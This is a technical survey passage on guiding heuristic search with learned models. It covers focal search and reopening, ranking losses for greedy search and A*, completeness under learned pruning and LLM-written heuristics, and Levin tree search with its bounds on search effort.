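The experiments used 100 standard 15-puzzles and a network trained on 1.5 million examples, with an accuracy of 87.5%. At w = 2, focal search with discrepancies needed about a tenth as many expansions as weighted A*. It saved less time than that because running the network on one processor core made each expansion about ten times slower. Following the policy directly, with a search added to keep it complete, solved very few puzzles within 1.5 times the optimal cost. The advantage of focal search over weighted A* disappeared as w approached 1.

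*Learning Neural Priority Functions for Search-based Planning using Sufficient Conditions* trains a network on g, h and an encoding of the map, and the network's output can replace the whole score. The paper builds on conditions published in 2019 under which a score guarantees the factor w without reopening any state. For example, the score must rise at least as fast with h as with g. Training penalises violations of these conditions but can't exclude them, so the network's score alone doesn't guarantee the factor. Focal search with reopening restores the guarantee.

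The penalties still reduced repeated work in the tests, which allowed solutions up to three times the optimal cost. In robot navigation with orientation, reopened states made up 1.2% of expansions for focal search with the penalised network, compared with 18.6% with a network trained only to predict costs. With the penalised network, focal search made 0.63 times as many expansions as A*, compared with 0.99 times as many with the other network. On the 24-puzzle, weighted A* without reopening expanded slightly fewer states than focal search with the penalised network (0.32 times as many as A*, against 0.36), but its solutions cost 60% more than the optimum, while those from focal search were almost optimal.

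Slow neural networks remain a problem for all these designs. *Non-Blocking Batch A\* (Technical Report)* (2022) keeps expanding states using a fast heuristic while it collects a batch for the network, and it retains a suboptimality bound. Whether it beat a version of focal search that expands several states at a time depended on the batch size and the quality of the fast heuristic. *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Batching Heuristic Operations in Depth-First Heuristic Search* (2025) applies batching to depth-first search, which uses much less memory than A\*.

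### Repeated expansions

A* with a consistent heuristic never has to reopen a state, but focal search may, because the model can lead it to a state along a suboptimal path first. In the example, the search reached C through B and expanded it at g = 5. If it had expanded A before selecting the goal, it would have found a path to C with cost 4.

Leaving C closed at that point would make the lower bound false. The frontier would contain only D and G, both with f = 7, so f_min would be 7. The search would return the solution of cost 7 with a ratio of 7/7 = 1, which marks it as optimal, although the optimal cost is 6. The proof requires the frontier to contain a state that is on an optimal path and has an exact g, and this frontier would contain no such state.

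A search that never reopens states can also miss the only solution. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (Yakovlev, Andreychuk and Stern, 2020) gives an example in which a robot avoiding moving obstacles has to pass through a place that an obstacle blocks from time 10 onwards. Moving there from the preceding place takes 3 time units. The search first reaches the preceding place at time 8, which is too late. Another route gets there at time 6, but a search that keeps the state closed never uses it and finds no solution.

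Reopening has the same exponential worst case as in A*. Yakovlev and colleagues found that repeated expansions and running time rose sharply at intermediate values of w. They suggest that such a w is large enough for the search to reach states by poor paths, but too small for it to finish without correcting them. Weighted search with reopening did better than focal search when w was close to 1, and focal search did as well or better when w was large.

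### A lower bound that stops rising

Focal search can't return a solution until f_min reaches C*/w, because before that the limit w · f_min is below the optimal cost C*. If C* = 30 and w = 1.5, f_min has to reach 20 first, even if the model has already led the search to an optimal solution.

To raise f_min, the search has to expand every state with the lowest f. The model may rank those states low and keep selecting others, so f_min can stay the same for thousands of expansions. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu, Le and colleagues, 2026) follows the model with probability p and otherwise expands a state with the lowest f. Both choices are eligible, so the proof of the factor w applies for any p.

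They compared this with ordinary focal search at seven values of w from 1.05 to 2, with p = 0.7. The guidance was hand-written, so the experiments test the schedule and not a learned model.

| Problems | Solved, ordinary / probabilistic | Mean time, ordinary / probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 44.3% / 83.6% | 169 s / 51 s |
| Travelling salesperson, 40 cities | 78.6% / 99.4% | 83 s / 4 s |
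| Travelling salesperson, 50 cities | 58.3% / 96.4% | 135 s / 15 s |
| Pancake sorting | 70.2% / 72.0% | 90 s / 85 s |

On one hard 15-puzzle at w = 1.25, ordinary focal search needed 444,774 expansions and the probabilistic version needed 43,972. Each rise in f_min made a batch of new states eligible, and some of them were useful.

In pancake sorting, where each action flips the top part of a stack, the extra expansions were mostly wasted. On one stack of 101 pancakes, f_min stayed at 98 throughout, so the limit at w = 1.25 was 122.5 from the start. Both versions returned a solution of cost 117, which was already below that limit and provably within 20% of the optimum (117/98 ≈ 1.19). Ordinary focal search took 147 expansions, and the probabilistic version took the same 147 plus 30 others. Across the pancake problems that both versions solved, the probabilistic one needed about 1.35 times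 as many expansions. It also took nearly twice as long on the 50-city problems at w = 2, all of which both versions solved, and no value of p was best everywhere.

Focal-MHA* deals with the same problem by expanding a lowest-f state in every round. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds*, do all of these expansions before focal search begins. Their planner finds paths for many robots that must not collide, and uses focal search to plan one robot's path at a time, favouring paths with few collisions. It first runs A* to find the cost C* of that robot's shortest path, then runs focal search with the limit set to w · C* from the start. Although this means two searches per path, it cut the average running time by 23.5% when the map was moderately or very crowded. The method saves time because one robot's shortest path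 is quick to find, and it would not help on problems where finding C* is the hard part.

### Anytime search and branch and bound

An anytime search returns a solution early and keeps improving it until time runs out. Let U be the cost of the best solution so far. The search can discard any state with f ≥ U, because no solution through it along the path found is cheaper than U. *Scalable Algorithms with Provable Optimality Bounds for the Multiple Watchman Route Problem* (2026), which plans routes for several agents that together must see a whole area, restricts focal search to states with

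f(n) < min{U, w · f_min}

so every new solution improves on the last. As the search goes on, U falls and f_min rises. A user who stops with U = 30 and f_min = 20 knows that the solution is within 1.5 times the optimum. At U = 27 and f_min = 24 the ratio is 1.125, and once f_min reaches 27 the solution is optimal.

The quality of the ordering matters most for early solutions. Vu and colleagues tested anytime versions of their search on a routing problem where a tour must cover a required number of customers. The probabilistic version found solutions to 189 of 234 medium-sized problems, while the ordinary version found solutions to 82. *A-MHA\** (2025) presents an anytime version of Multi-Heuristic A\*, which combines several inadmissible heuristics with an admissible one to find a path quickly and then improve it.

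Branch and bound is the depth-first form of the same idea. The program follows one path as far as it can, backs up, and tries the next action, pruning any branch where g + h ≥ U. A learned model can decide which action to try first, but only the admissible heuristic may prune. While U is above C*, every state reached along an optimal path has g + h ≤ C* < U, so the program can't prune that path before it finds an optimal solution. If the space is finite and paths don't repeat states, the program therefore ends with an optimal solution, whatever order the model chooses.

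On the seven-state graph, with a perfect ordering, the program tries A first and immediately finds the optimal solution S–A–C–G, which sets U = 6. It prunes D, whose f is 7, but not B, whose f is 5. It then expands B, prunes both successors and stops after four expansions. With a bad ordering, the program first finds a solution of cost 11 through D and E, then solutions of cost 9 and 7 through B, and finally the one of cost 6. It returns the same solution, but after seven expansions.

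### Finding a solution and proving it optimal

Even the perfect ordering had to expand B, after the program already held the optimal solution. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had already argued that such expansions are unavoidable. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, worked out when this is true. They consider states that the search can reach by a path on which every state, including the last, has f < C*. A* expands all of them, however it breaks ties. Their theorem is that every other algorithm must also expand them, under these conditions:

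- The heuristic is consistent on the problem in question.
- The algorithm returns an optimal solution on every problem where the heuristic is admissible.
- The algorithm works forwards from the start and expands only states that it has already generated.

*On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\** (Holte and Zilles, 2019) states that the proof also requires the algorithm to be deterministic and to learn about the state space only by expanding states.

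The proof takes an algorithm that solves a problem without expanding such a state n, and adds to the graph an action from n to a new goal, at a cost slightly above h(n). The heuristic is still consistent, and the new solution costs less than C*. But the algorithm never expands n, so it gets the same information as before and returns its old solution, which is no longer optimal. In the example, Dechter and Pearl's construction adds an action of cost 3.5 from B, which gives a solution of cost 5.5.

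This argument also applies to learned models. A network may give B a very low rank, and may be right about the original graph, but it gives B the same rank in the changed graph, where B leads to the best solution. An algorithm that skips B because of that rank is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

Consistency matters to the theorem because an inconsistent heuristic can contain information that A* ignores. In an example by Holte and Zilles, one solution costs 10, and the cheapest path to a state Y costs 2 and goes through a state X with f = 21. Since X's estimate is admissible, Y must be at least 19 from the goal. Y's own estimate is much lower, so A* expands Y, while an algorithm that compares the two estimates can skip it. Holte and Zilles use this example to disprove Dechter and Pearl's claim that, even with inconsistent heuristics, A* is unbeatable among algorithms that return an optimal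 solution whenever A* does.

The same construction gives a limit for bounded-suboptimal search. An algorithm that returns a solution of cost U and guarantees the factor w has to expand every state it can reach through states with f < U/w. Otherwise a new goal could bring the optimum below U/w. Suppose 2^k states have f below k and C* = 30. Proving a solution of cost 30 optimal takes about a billion expansions, while proving it within a factor of 1.5 takes about a million, because only states with f below 20 have to be expanded. This is also why Araneda and colleagues' policy stopped helping as w approached 1, because nearly all the work then went into the proof, which the policy doesn't affect.

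Better ordering does help the proof a little when w > 1, since a lower-cost solution reduces U/w. A proof of optimality requires U to equal C*, so only raising the lower bounds can shrink the required set. If h(B) were 5, its true value, B's f would be 7, and branch and bound with the perfect ordering would stop after three expansions. A learned pattern or a heuristic with a machine-checked proof can raise the bounds in this way, but an unrestricted network can't. Algorithms outside the theorem's conditions, such as those that also search backwards from the goal, may prove optimality with fewer expansions.

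## Learned rankings, pruning and completeness

A single overestimate can make A* return a suboptimal solution, but completeness is much less sensitive to error. In a finite space, A* and greedy best-first search will find a solution if one exists, however wrong the model's estimates are, as long as the search keeps every state it generates.

### Completeness with an arbitrary heuristic

A* with reopening finds a solution if one exists, even in an infinite space, provided that each state has finitely many successors and every action costs at least some fixed δ > 0. This holds for any finite, non-negative heuristic h, however inaccurate.

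As in the optimality proof, until the search ends, the frontier contains a state n that is on a cheapest solution path and has an exact g. This holds for any heuristic. Let M be the largest value of g + h along that path, using exact g values. Then f(n) ≤ M, so A* never expands a state whose f is above M.

Since h is never negative, every state that A* expands has g ≤ M, and the path to it has at most M/δ actions. Only finitely many paths are that short, and A* re-expands a state only after finding a cheaper path to it, so the number of expansions is finite. The frontier can't become empty because it contains n, so A* can stop only by selecting a goal.

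This guarantee does not usefully bound the search time. If the only solution to a unit-cost problem has ten steps but the model estimates 1,000 for the state just before the goal, M is 1,009. A* may then explore paths of up to 1,009 actions before it returns the ten-step solution.

Negative values, which models that learn a ranking often give, can break the proof in an infinite space. If h falls by 2 at every step along an endless path of unit-cost actions, f falls by 1 at every step, and A* may follow the path forever. Raising every value below some −B to −B restores the guarantee, because expanded states then have g ≤ M + B.

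Greedy best-first search is complete on a finite state space if it keeps a list of visited states. It expands each state at most once, so it must stop. Suppose it stopped with an empty frontier although a solution existed. It would have expanded the start and generated the next state on the solution path. Since the frontier is empty, it would have expanded that state too, and so on until it generated the goal, which is a contradiction. The proof makes no assumptions about the heuristic h.

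In an infinite space, greedy search can run forever, even with an admissible heuristic. Suppose the start leads to A, which is one step from the goal, and also to an endless chain x₁, x₂, x₃, .... If h(A) = 1 and every state in the chain has h = 0, greedy search always expands the next state in the chain and never expands A. With the same values and unit costs, A* expands at most x₁ and x₂ before A, because x₃ has an f of 3 and A has an f of 2.

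### Learning an order instead of a cost

Greedy search needs only a ranking of the states, and even exact remaining costs can lead it to a suboptimal plan. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two routes, one with action costs 8 and 3 and the other with 2, 4 and 4. After the first step, the true remaining costs, h*, are 3 and 8. Greedy search with h* therefore takes the first route, with a total cost of 11 instead of 10.

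Chrestien and colleagues call a heuristic a perfect ranking if the next state on some optimal path always has a strictly lower score than every other state in the frontier. They prove that a search expands only states on one optimal path exactly when its heuristic is a perfect ranking. A* with h* can expand states off that path because of ties. For example, when an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only left or down, all 70 routes are optimal and every state ties at f = 8.

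To train a ranking, they run along a known solution and compare each state s on it with every competitor t in the frontier at that point. Each pair adds this to the loss:

log(1 + exp(score(s) − score(t)))

The score is h for greedy search and g + h for A*. The loss is near 0 when s scores well below t and grows roughly linearly with the gap when s scores above t.

Cost regression can mislead the search when it is trained only on states on the solution path. A network can fit the costs of these states perfectly and still give lower estimates to states off the path, which lead the search away from it. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example in which a cost model and a ranking model both reach zero training loss, but greedy search finds a plan in linear time only with the ranking model.

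Chrestien and colleagues trained the same networks with each loss and counted how many test problems each search solved:

| Test problems | Search | Ranking for A* | Ranking for greedy search | Cost regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | A* | 91% | 85% | 36% |
| | Greedy | 92% | 85% | 76% |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | A* | 55% | 49% | 42% |
| | Greedy | 51% | 49% | 43% |
| Mazes with teleports, 60 × 60 | A* | 49% | 37% | 32% |
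| | Greedy | 42% | 48% | 34% |

The Sokoban networks had trained on puzzles with three boxes, and the maze networks on 15 × 15 mazes. With A*, the ranking loss designed for that search beat cost regression on all 16 sets of test problems. With greedy search, the loss designed for it won on 12 sets and tied on four.

The maze results also show that a ranking trained for one search can do worse in the other. Even a change to h that preserves the order can make A* return a different solution. For example, squaring every estimate in the seven-state graph from the introduction has no effect on greedy search. But A* now gives A a priority of 2 + 16 = 18 and B a priority of 2 + 9 = 11, so it expands B, then C, and returns a solution of cost 7 instead of 6.

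In *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, Hao, Trevizan and colleagues train on far fewer pairs than the earlier method. They require each state on the solution to rank ahead of its parent and its siblings. Because rankings are transitive, the state then also ranks ahead of every state its parent ranks ahead of. With four successors per state and a 50-step solution, this takes 200 pairs instead of 3,825. They prove that greedy search with such a ranking returns an optimal plan when every action costs one.

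They tested two network designs on the 900 tasks of the 2023 planning competition's learning track, with 30 minutes per task:

| Training target | GOOSE network | STRIPS-HGN network |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 345 | 233 |
| Perfect ranking (Chrestien and colleagues) | 389 | 111 |
| Parent and sibling ranking (Hao and colleagues) | 421 | 307 |

Perfect ranking did worse than cost regression with STRIPS-HGN, a network that is slow to train and failed to converge in two domains on the larger set of pairs. The FF heuristic, which is not learned, solved 430 tasks, more than any of the networks. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the time the networks take to evaluate each state, since their best ranking generally needed fewer expansions than FF.

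Models that need less computation reduce this problem. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used linear models on features computed from a graph of the task, and solved 520 of the same tasks with a ranking and 502 with cost estimates. LAMA, a strong planner that doesn't use learning, solved 557. Ranking for planning is older than these networks. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) used a support vector machine to learn rankings, which beat least-squares regression.

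A model can also rank the actions available in a state. In *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning*, Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this is easier to learn because the ranking only has to be locally consistent. *GADAR* (2026) extends action ranking to a single network for all domains and builds plans without search. But Chen and colleagues point out that simply executing the top-ranked action gives up completeness.

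### Rankings that lead straight to a goal

Some rankings are good enough that a program needs no frontier. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, in *Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains*, define them using alive states, which are states that are reachable from the start, solvable and not goals. They use two conditions:

- A heuristic is descending if every alive state has a successor with a lower value.
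- A heuristic avoids dead ends if every lower-valued successor of an alive state is solvable.

Hill climbing, which moves to any successor with a lower value, then always reaches a goal if the task is solvable. The first condition guarantees that such a successor exists, and the second guarantees that it is a goal or another alive state. Because the value falls with every move, the search never repeats a state, so in a finite space it must reach a goal. If the values are whole numbers, it needs at most h(start) − min h moves. The values don't have to be close to the real costs.

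These conditions cover states that hill climbing would never visit, so *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) uses a weaker property from earlier work. A heuristic is called direct if the conditions hold at every alive state reachable from the start by moves that lower the heuristic value.

One system prompts a language model to write a heuristic in Python, then follows every move that lowers the heuristic value on small training tasks, looking for a state where hill climbing would get stuck. If it finds one, it prompts the model for a new heuristic, giving it that state and its successors with their heuristic values.

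One such failure came from Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Block 1 was on block 2, block 3 was on block 4, and the goal was to swap the upper two. The first heuristic gave this state a value of 4, but picking up either of those blocks raised the value to 5, because the formula counted them as in each other's way only after one was picked up. The repaired heuristic counts this conflict from the start and gives the state a value of 6, so picking up either block lowers the value.

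Hill climbing with the repaired heuristics solved an average of 623.3 of the 900 competition tasks over three runs, with five minutes per task. The main comparison was the method from *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which has a language model write 25 heuristics per domain and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks. That method solved 573 tasks with greedy search and 430 with hill climbing. The repair loop needed an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain.

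Only one of the 2,700 test runs got stuck, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are effectively direct on the test tasks. This goes a little further than the evidence, because about 830 runs reached the time limit and some of them might have got stuck later. Each successful run also followed only one path, while directness covers every path of value-lowering moves. Unlike the LeanPlan heuristics, these heuristics have no proof.

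Enforced hill climbing, from *The FF Planning System* (2011), can work with a heuristic that isn't descending. When no successor has a lower value, it runs a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state that does. Suppose only goals have the value 0 and all other values are positive whole numbers. If the breadth-first search fails, no goal is reachable from the current state, so that state is a dead end. Enforced hill climbing is therefore complete on any finite task without dead ends. On other tasks it may enter a dead end and fail, because it has discarded the alternatives.

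### How a search loses solutions

Beam search saves memory by keeping only the k highest-ranked states at each depth and discarding the rest. Suppose B in the seven-state graph has no outgoing actions. With k = 1, beam search keeps only B, because B has the lowest h of the start's three successors, and then fails because B has no successors. With k = 2, it also keeps A and finds the solution.

Beam search with width k only needs a ranking that keeps some state on a solution path among the top k at every depth. But a wider beam can miss a solution that a narrower one finds. Suppose lower values rank higher, and the start leads to X, with a value of 1, and Y, with a value of 2. X leads to Z, which has a value of 5 and is next to the goal, while Y leads to two dead ends with values of 1. A beam of width 1 follows X and Z to the goal. A beam of width 2 also keeps Y, then keeps Y's two dead ends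 and discards Z.

A top-k action filter keeps only the k actions that the model ranks highest in each state and discards the rest. With 20 actions per state, keeping five cuts the number of ten-step sequences by a factor of about a million. The search is still complete for this smaller space, but the space may not contain a solution. A policy that assigns zero probability to a necessary action can have the same effect.

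A learned dead-end detector removes states by giving them an infinite value. If it rejects a solvable state, the search can lose the only solution, whereas missing a dead end only wastes time. Rejecting a solvable state can also invalidate the bound on solution cost based on total inconsistency, which, as Futuhi and Sturtevant note, requires a finite value wherever a goal is reachable.

A detector doesn't have to be right about every solvable state. *Correlation Complexity Under Variant Descending and Dead-End Avoiding Heuristics* relaxes the descending condition so that some solvable states may have infinite values. The start must have a finite value, and every alive state with a finite value must have a successor with a lower one. If the heuristic also avoids dead ends, hill climbing still reaches a goal, because it never has to enter a state with an infinite value. A detector's average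 accuracy doesn't show whether it meets this condition.

### Language models that supply the successors

A language model can also make a search incomplete by leaving out successors. In Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model proposes a few next steps from each partial solution and selects which to keep. One test problem was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, the only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which must start by dividing 8 by 3. If the model proposes only steps that give whole numbers, the search cannot find this solution, however long it runs.

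Thought of Search, a 2024 method by Michael Katz and colleagues, has a language model write the successor function and the goal test as code, which an ordinary search then runs. In the Game of 24, a correct successor function generates at most 36 moves from the first state, 18 from the next and 6 from the last. The search can try all of these sequences, at most 3,888, without calling the model again, and if none works, the puzzle has no solution.

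The code can still be wrong. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines a learned model of a domain's actions as sound if it contains only real transitions and complete if it contains all of them. Checking the final plan against the real rules will reveal an invented transition if the plan uses it. A missing transition is harder to detect, because the search just ends without a plan. Corrêa and colleagues avoid both problems by having the language model write only the heuristic, while the planner still generates the successors.

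Losing completeness may matter little to a user with a time limit, who can't tell a search that would finish after the limit from one that would never finish. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* reports tests in which soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary. Hill climbing with direct heuristics also solved more tasks than the complete greedy searches in the same comparison. Completeness matters more when a user wants to conclude from a failed search that no solution exists.

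### Repairs and what they cost

A search is fair if it eventually expands every state it generates. A fair search is complete even in an infinite space, and the argument is the same as for greedy search. Expanding each state on a solution path generates the next one, which is eventually expanded too, so the search reaches the goal. Automated theorem provers depend on a similar fairness property.

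One way to make greedy search fair is to alternate between two queues, one ordered by the model and the other by age. Every state then has only finitely many others ahead of it in the second queue. In the example with the endless chain, the search expands the start, then x₁ from the model's queue, then A from the age queue, which leads to the goal. The drawback is that half of all expansions don't use the model's ranking.

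*The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) also keeps a separate queue for each of several heuristics. This can help when one heuristic is misleading, but it doesn't guarantee fairness in an infinite space, since all the heuristics might favour the same endless path.

Random expansion gives a weaker guarantee than the age queue, where the hundredth state to enter waits for at most 100 of that queue's turns. Suppose the search expands a random frontier state 20% of the time and follows the model otherwise. If no state has more than some fixed number of successors, the search eventually expands any given state with probability 1, because the frontier grows slowly enough, but this can take extremely long. If each expansion adds three new states, the frontier grows by two each time, and after t expansions the chance of randomly picking a particular state next is about 0.2/(2t). If the model never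 picks that state, the number of expansions must grow about a thousandfold to halve the chance that the state is still unexpanded.

Beam search becomes complete in a finite space if the program restarts it with double the width after each failure and keeps a list of visited states in each run. Eventually a run discards nothing, which makes it an ordinary breadth-first search. If all runs go equally deep, the earlier ones together take less work than the last, so the main problem is memory, because the final beam may have to hold every state at some depth. In an infinite space a narrow beam might never stop, so each run also needs a depth limit that increases from run to run.

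The same approach works for filters. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (2020) compares its learned method with a simple one that first plans using only the objects named in the goal, then adds objects directly related to those, and so on. If the simple method still finds no plan, it runs the planner on the full problem, though every failed attempt adds to the total time.

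A search can also delay states instead of deleting them. After trying the top five actions in a state, it can put the state back in the frontier with a worse score and try the next five later. Similarly, a dead-end detector can return a large finite value instead of infinity. Chrestien and colleagues note that people who train on costs already do this because an infinite target would give infinite gradients. In a finite space, mistaking a solvable state for a dead end then only delays the solution. However, the frontier takes up more memory, and if the task has no solution, the search must work through every suspected dead end before it can report that none exists.

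A planner can also run an incomplete method first and switch to a complete search if it fails, as *Marvin* (2011) does with enforced hill climbing. In one case, hill climbing got stuck and the exhaustive search did not finish within the 30-minute limit. In two others, a version that was worse at escaping from plateaus did better overall because its hill climbing failed sooner, which left more time for the complete search.

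## Learned policies and bounds on search effort

Completeness puts no limit on how long a search takes, but a policy can, because the probabilities it gives to the actions in a state add up to at most 1. For a path from the start to node n, let π(n) be the product of the probabilities of its actions. This is the chance of following the whole path when each action is drawn at random from the policy. A policy that makes one solution probable leaves little probability for other paths, and a search can use this to limit how many of them it tries before that solution.

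The searches in this section build a tree in which each node is a path from the start. A state reached by two paths therefore appears as two nodes, unless the search detects the duplicate. A node's depth d is the number of actions on its path.

### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) shows with a small counterexample that always expanding the most probable node can fail to find the goal. Suppose the start has two actions, each with probability 1/2. One leads into an endless chain where every state has a single action, so every node in it has π = 1/2. The other leads to a state with two actions, each with probability 1/2, one of which reaches the goal. The goal has π = 1/4, but the frontier always contains a chain node with π = 1/2, so the search never selects the goal.

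Levin tree search fixes this by expanding the node with the lowest value of (d + 1)/π(n). It is based on a 1973 method by Leonid Levin that weighs probability against computation time. In the counterexample, the value of a chain node at depth d is 2(d + 1), which grows with depth, and the value of the goal is 3/(1/4) = 12. The search therefore selects the goal after expanding at most five chain nodes.

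For any solution of depth d and probability π, Levin tree search is guaranteed to make at most (d + 1)/π expansions, counting the goal as an expansion. If there are several solutions, the lowest of these values is the limit.

The proof starts from the fact that the score rises along every path, because d grows and π never does. When the search selects a goal with score c, every node it has expanded therefore has a score of at most c. These nodes form a tree. The path to a leaf of this tree at depth d contains d + 1 nodes, and since the leaf's score is at most c, d + 1 ≤ c · π(leaf). Every node in the tree lies on the path to some leaf, so

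expansions ≤ Σ (d + 1) ≤ c · Σ π(leaf) ≤ c

where both sums run over the leaves. The last step holds because no leaf lies on the path to another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Since c is the lowest score of any goal, this proves the bound.

The proof does not require the policy to be accurate. It holds for any trained network whose outputs are probabilities, and a poor network only makes the bound larger.

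The proof counts some nodes many times, including the start, which it counts once for every leaf. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) avoids much of this repeated counting by scoring a node with the sum of 1/π over all the nodes on its path, including the start and the node itself. The sum also bounds the number of expansions, and it never exceeds 1 + d/π.

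| Solution | (d + 1)/π | Sum of 1/π |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, each with probability 0.9 | 32 | 20 |
| 10 steps, each 0.5 | 11,264 | 2,047 |
| 50 steps, each 0.95 | 663 | 241 |
| 50 steps, each 0.9 | 9,896 | 1,931 |
| 10 steps, the last 0.001 and the others 0.9 | 28,393 | 2,598 |
| 10 steps, the first 0.001 and the others 0.9 | 28,393 | 16,813 |

If the policy gives a single correct action a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the original bound grows by a factor of 900. The newer bound also shows that such a mistake adds more search near the start, where the search has to explore the alternatives to a greater depth before it returns to the correct action. If a solution takes 50 steps and the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.95, simply following the policy usually fails, but Levin tree search is guaranteed to find a solution within 663 expansions.

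A user can't calculate the bound before the search because π depends on a solution not yet found. But if the search expands a million nodes without finding a solution, any solution that exists must have (d + 1)/π above a million. For a ten-step solution, this means the policy gives its steps a geometric mean probability below about 0.32.

### The bound does not cover solution cost

Levin tree search ignores action costs. On the seven-state graph from the introduction, where C* = 6, suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.3 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.1 to D from the start, and 0.3 to C and 0.7 to the goal from B. After the search expands the start, B has a value of 2/0.6 = 3.3, A has 6.7 and D has 20. The search expands B, which adds the goal at 3/0.42 = 7.1, then expands A and selects the goal. This solution costs 9. As with greedy search, no factor w limits how far a solution's cost can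 exceed C*.

The bound indirectly limits the number of actions, since a search can't return a path longer than the number of nodes it has expanded. If a known ten-step solution has a bound of 32, the returned solution has at most 30 steps, which is three times as long. For larger bounds the limit is of little use.

Levin tree search can skip a node if it has already expanded the same state with at least as high a π, provided the policy depends only on the current state. If the policy also depends on earlier actions, the new path may give higher probabilities to the remaining steps, so skipping it could remove the solution that the bound refers to.

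### Zero probabilities and mixing

If the policy gives probability 0 to an action that every solution needs, the bound is infinite and the search may never find a solution. A program can prevent this by mixing the policy with a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability.

One way is to mix in a uniform policy at every step. With four actions and 1% of the weight on the uniform policy, each probability p becomes 0.99p + 0.0025, so no step can multiply the bound by more than 400. Mixing can raise the bound by a factor of at most 1/0.99 per step, or about 1.65 over 50 steps. Since every solution now has a positive probability, Levin tree search with this policy is complete even in an infinite space, without the age queue that greedy search needed.

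The other way is to average the two policies over whole paths. If each gets half the weight, the average gives every path at least half the probability that either policy gives it, so the bound is at most twice the smaller of the two policies' bounds. This protects against a learned policy that is wrong at every step. Suppose a network gives almost no probability to any step of a ten-step solution with four actions per state. Mixing at every step guarantees a bound of 11 × 400^10, or about 10^27, while averaging over paths guarantees 2 × 11 × 4^10, or about 23 million. Mixing at every step is better when the learned policy is wrong at only a few steps.

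Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They trained a network by reinforcement learning until sampling a single sequence of actions from it solved about 65% of levels. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000 in 6.6 million expansions, about 3.9 million of them on the two hardest levels. Mixing 1% of the uniform policy into the network's policy made many easy levels slightly slower to solve but reduced the total to 5.0 million. LAMA, a planner that doesn't use learning, needed 3.2 million expansions, although Levin tree search with the unmixed policy needed fewer than LAMA on the easiest 998 levels.

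### Sampling when there are many solutions

Levin tree search bases its guarantee on a single solution, so it gains nothing if thousands of improbable solutions are together quite probable. Suppose each state has two actions, each with probability 1/2, and half of the roughly a million nodes at depth 20 are goals. Levin tree search expands every shallower node first, which takes over a million expansions, while sampling one path of 20 actions from the policy finds a goal half the time.

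The difficulty is choosing how far to follow each sampled path. With too low a limit, the program never reaches a goal, and with too high a limit it wastes time on paths that have missed one. LubyTS, also from the 2018 paper, varies the limit in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, where the limit for the k-th path is the largest power of two that divides k. Let q be the total probability of all solutions with at most D nodes on their path, counting the start. The expected number of expansions is then at most

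D + (D/q) · (log₂(D/q) + 6.1)

for any D. In the example, D = 21 and q = 1/2, which gives about 500.

If such a tree has only one goal at depth d, however, LubyTS can need about d² times as many expansions as Levin tree search. LubyTS also never removes duplicate states, though it needs memory for only one path. Its bound is an average over random runs, so an unlucky run can take much longer, whereas the bound for Levin tree search holds on every run. The best sampling method solved about 90% of the Sokoban levels.

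### Adding a heuristic

Policy-guided Heuristic Search (PHS), from Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, combines a policy with an estimate of the work that remains. It expands the node with the lowest value of

φ(n) = η(n) · g(n)/π(n)

Here g(n) is the effort along the path to n. It equals d + 1 if every expansion counts as one, but effort could also be measured in computing time. The factor η(n) ≥ 1 comes from the heuristic and is larger when more work seems to remain. When η = 1 everywhere, PHS is the same as Levin tree search.

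The score may now fall along a path, so the analysis replaces φ(n) by the highest score of any node on the path to n, and η(n) by the factor η⁺(n) that would produce this score. For the returned solution n*, the total effort is at most

[g(n*)/π(n*)] · η⁺(n*) · Σ π(n)/η⁺(n)

where the sum runs over the leaves of the tree made up of all nodes that score no higher than n*. A good heuristic gives large factors to the leaves that lead nowhere, which makes the sum small. In a tree with two equally probable actions per state and one solution at depth 10, the bound without a heuristic is 11,264. If η is 1 along the solution path and infinite elsewhere, the bound falls to 11, the number of nodes on the path.

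A poor heuristic raises η⁺(n*) instead. Suppose that in the same tree, which continues below depth 10, η is 1 everywhere except at the state just before the goal, where it is 50. That state's score is 50 × 10 × 512 = 256,000, so the search first expands every node with a lower score, down to depth 14. It reaches the goal after about 32,700 expansions, compared with at most 2,047 without a heuristic. An overestimate can cause A* to return a suboptimal solution, whereas in PHS it weakens the guarantee on search effort.

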